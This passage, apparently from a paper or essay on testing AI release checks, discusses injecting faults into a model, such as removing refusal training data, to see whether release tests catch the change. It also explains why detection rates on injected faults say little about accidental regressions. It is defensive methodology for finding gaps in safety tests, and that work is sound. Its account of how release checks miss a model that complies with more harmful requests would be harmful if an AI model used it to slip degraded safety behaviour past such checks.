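These problems mostly affect what a developer can conclude when the tests catch a fault. Suppose a developer deletes some of the refusal examples from a model's training data and confirms with a large separate test that the new checkpoint complies with more harmful requests. If the checkpoint still passes the release tests, those tests have a gap. This conclusion doesn't depend on the competent programmer hypothesis or the coupling hypothesis, because one missed harmful fault is enough to prove it. The gap is worth closing if a similar loss of refusals could plausibly happen by accident, even from another cause.

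If the release tests catch an injected fault, the developer learns that the tests can detect that loss at that size. The tests may still miss a smaller loss of the same kind. The result also doesn't show whether they would catch increased sycophancy, wrong drug doses or any other fault, unless those faults are coupled to the injected one.

A high detection rate on injected faults may not apply to accidental regressions, because the developer chose the injected faults and accidental regressions have other causes. Suppose the tests catch nine of ten injected faults. If accidental regressions were like random draws from the same collection, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Since they are not, the true rate could be below 55%. Injecting 100 more faults of the same kinds would narrow the interval, but it still wouldn't apply to accidental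 regressions. The list of missed faults is therefore more useful to a developer than the detection rate, since each harmful one shows where to add a test.
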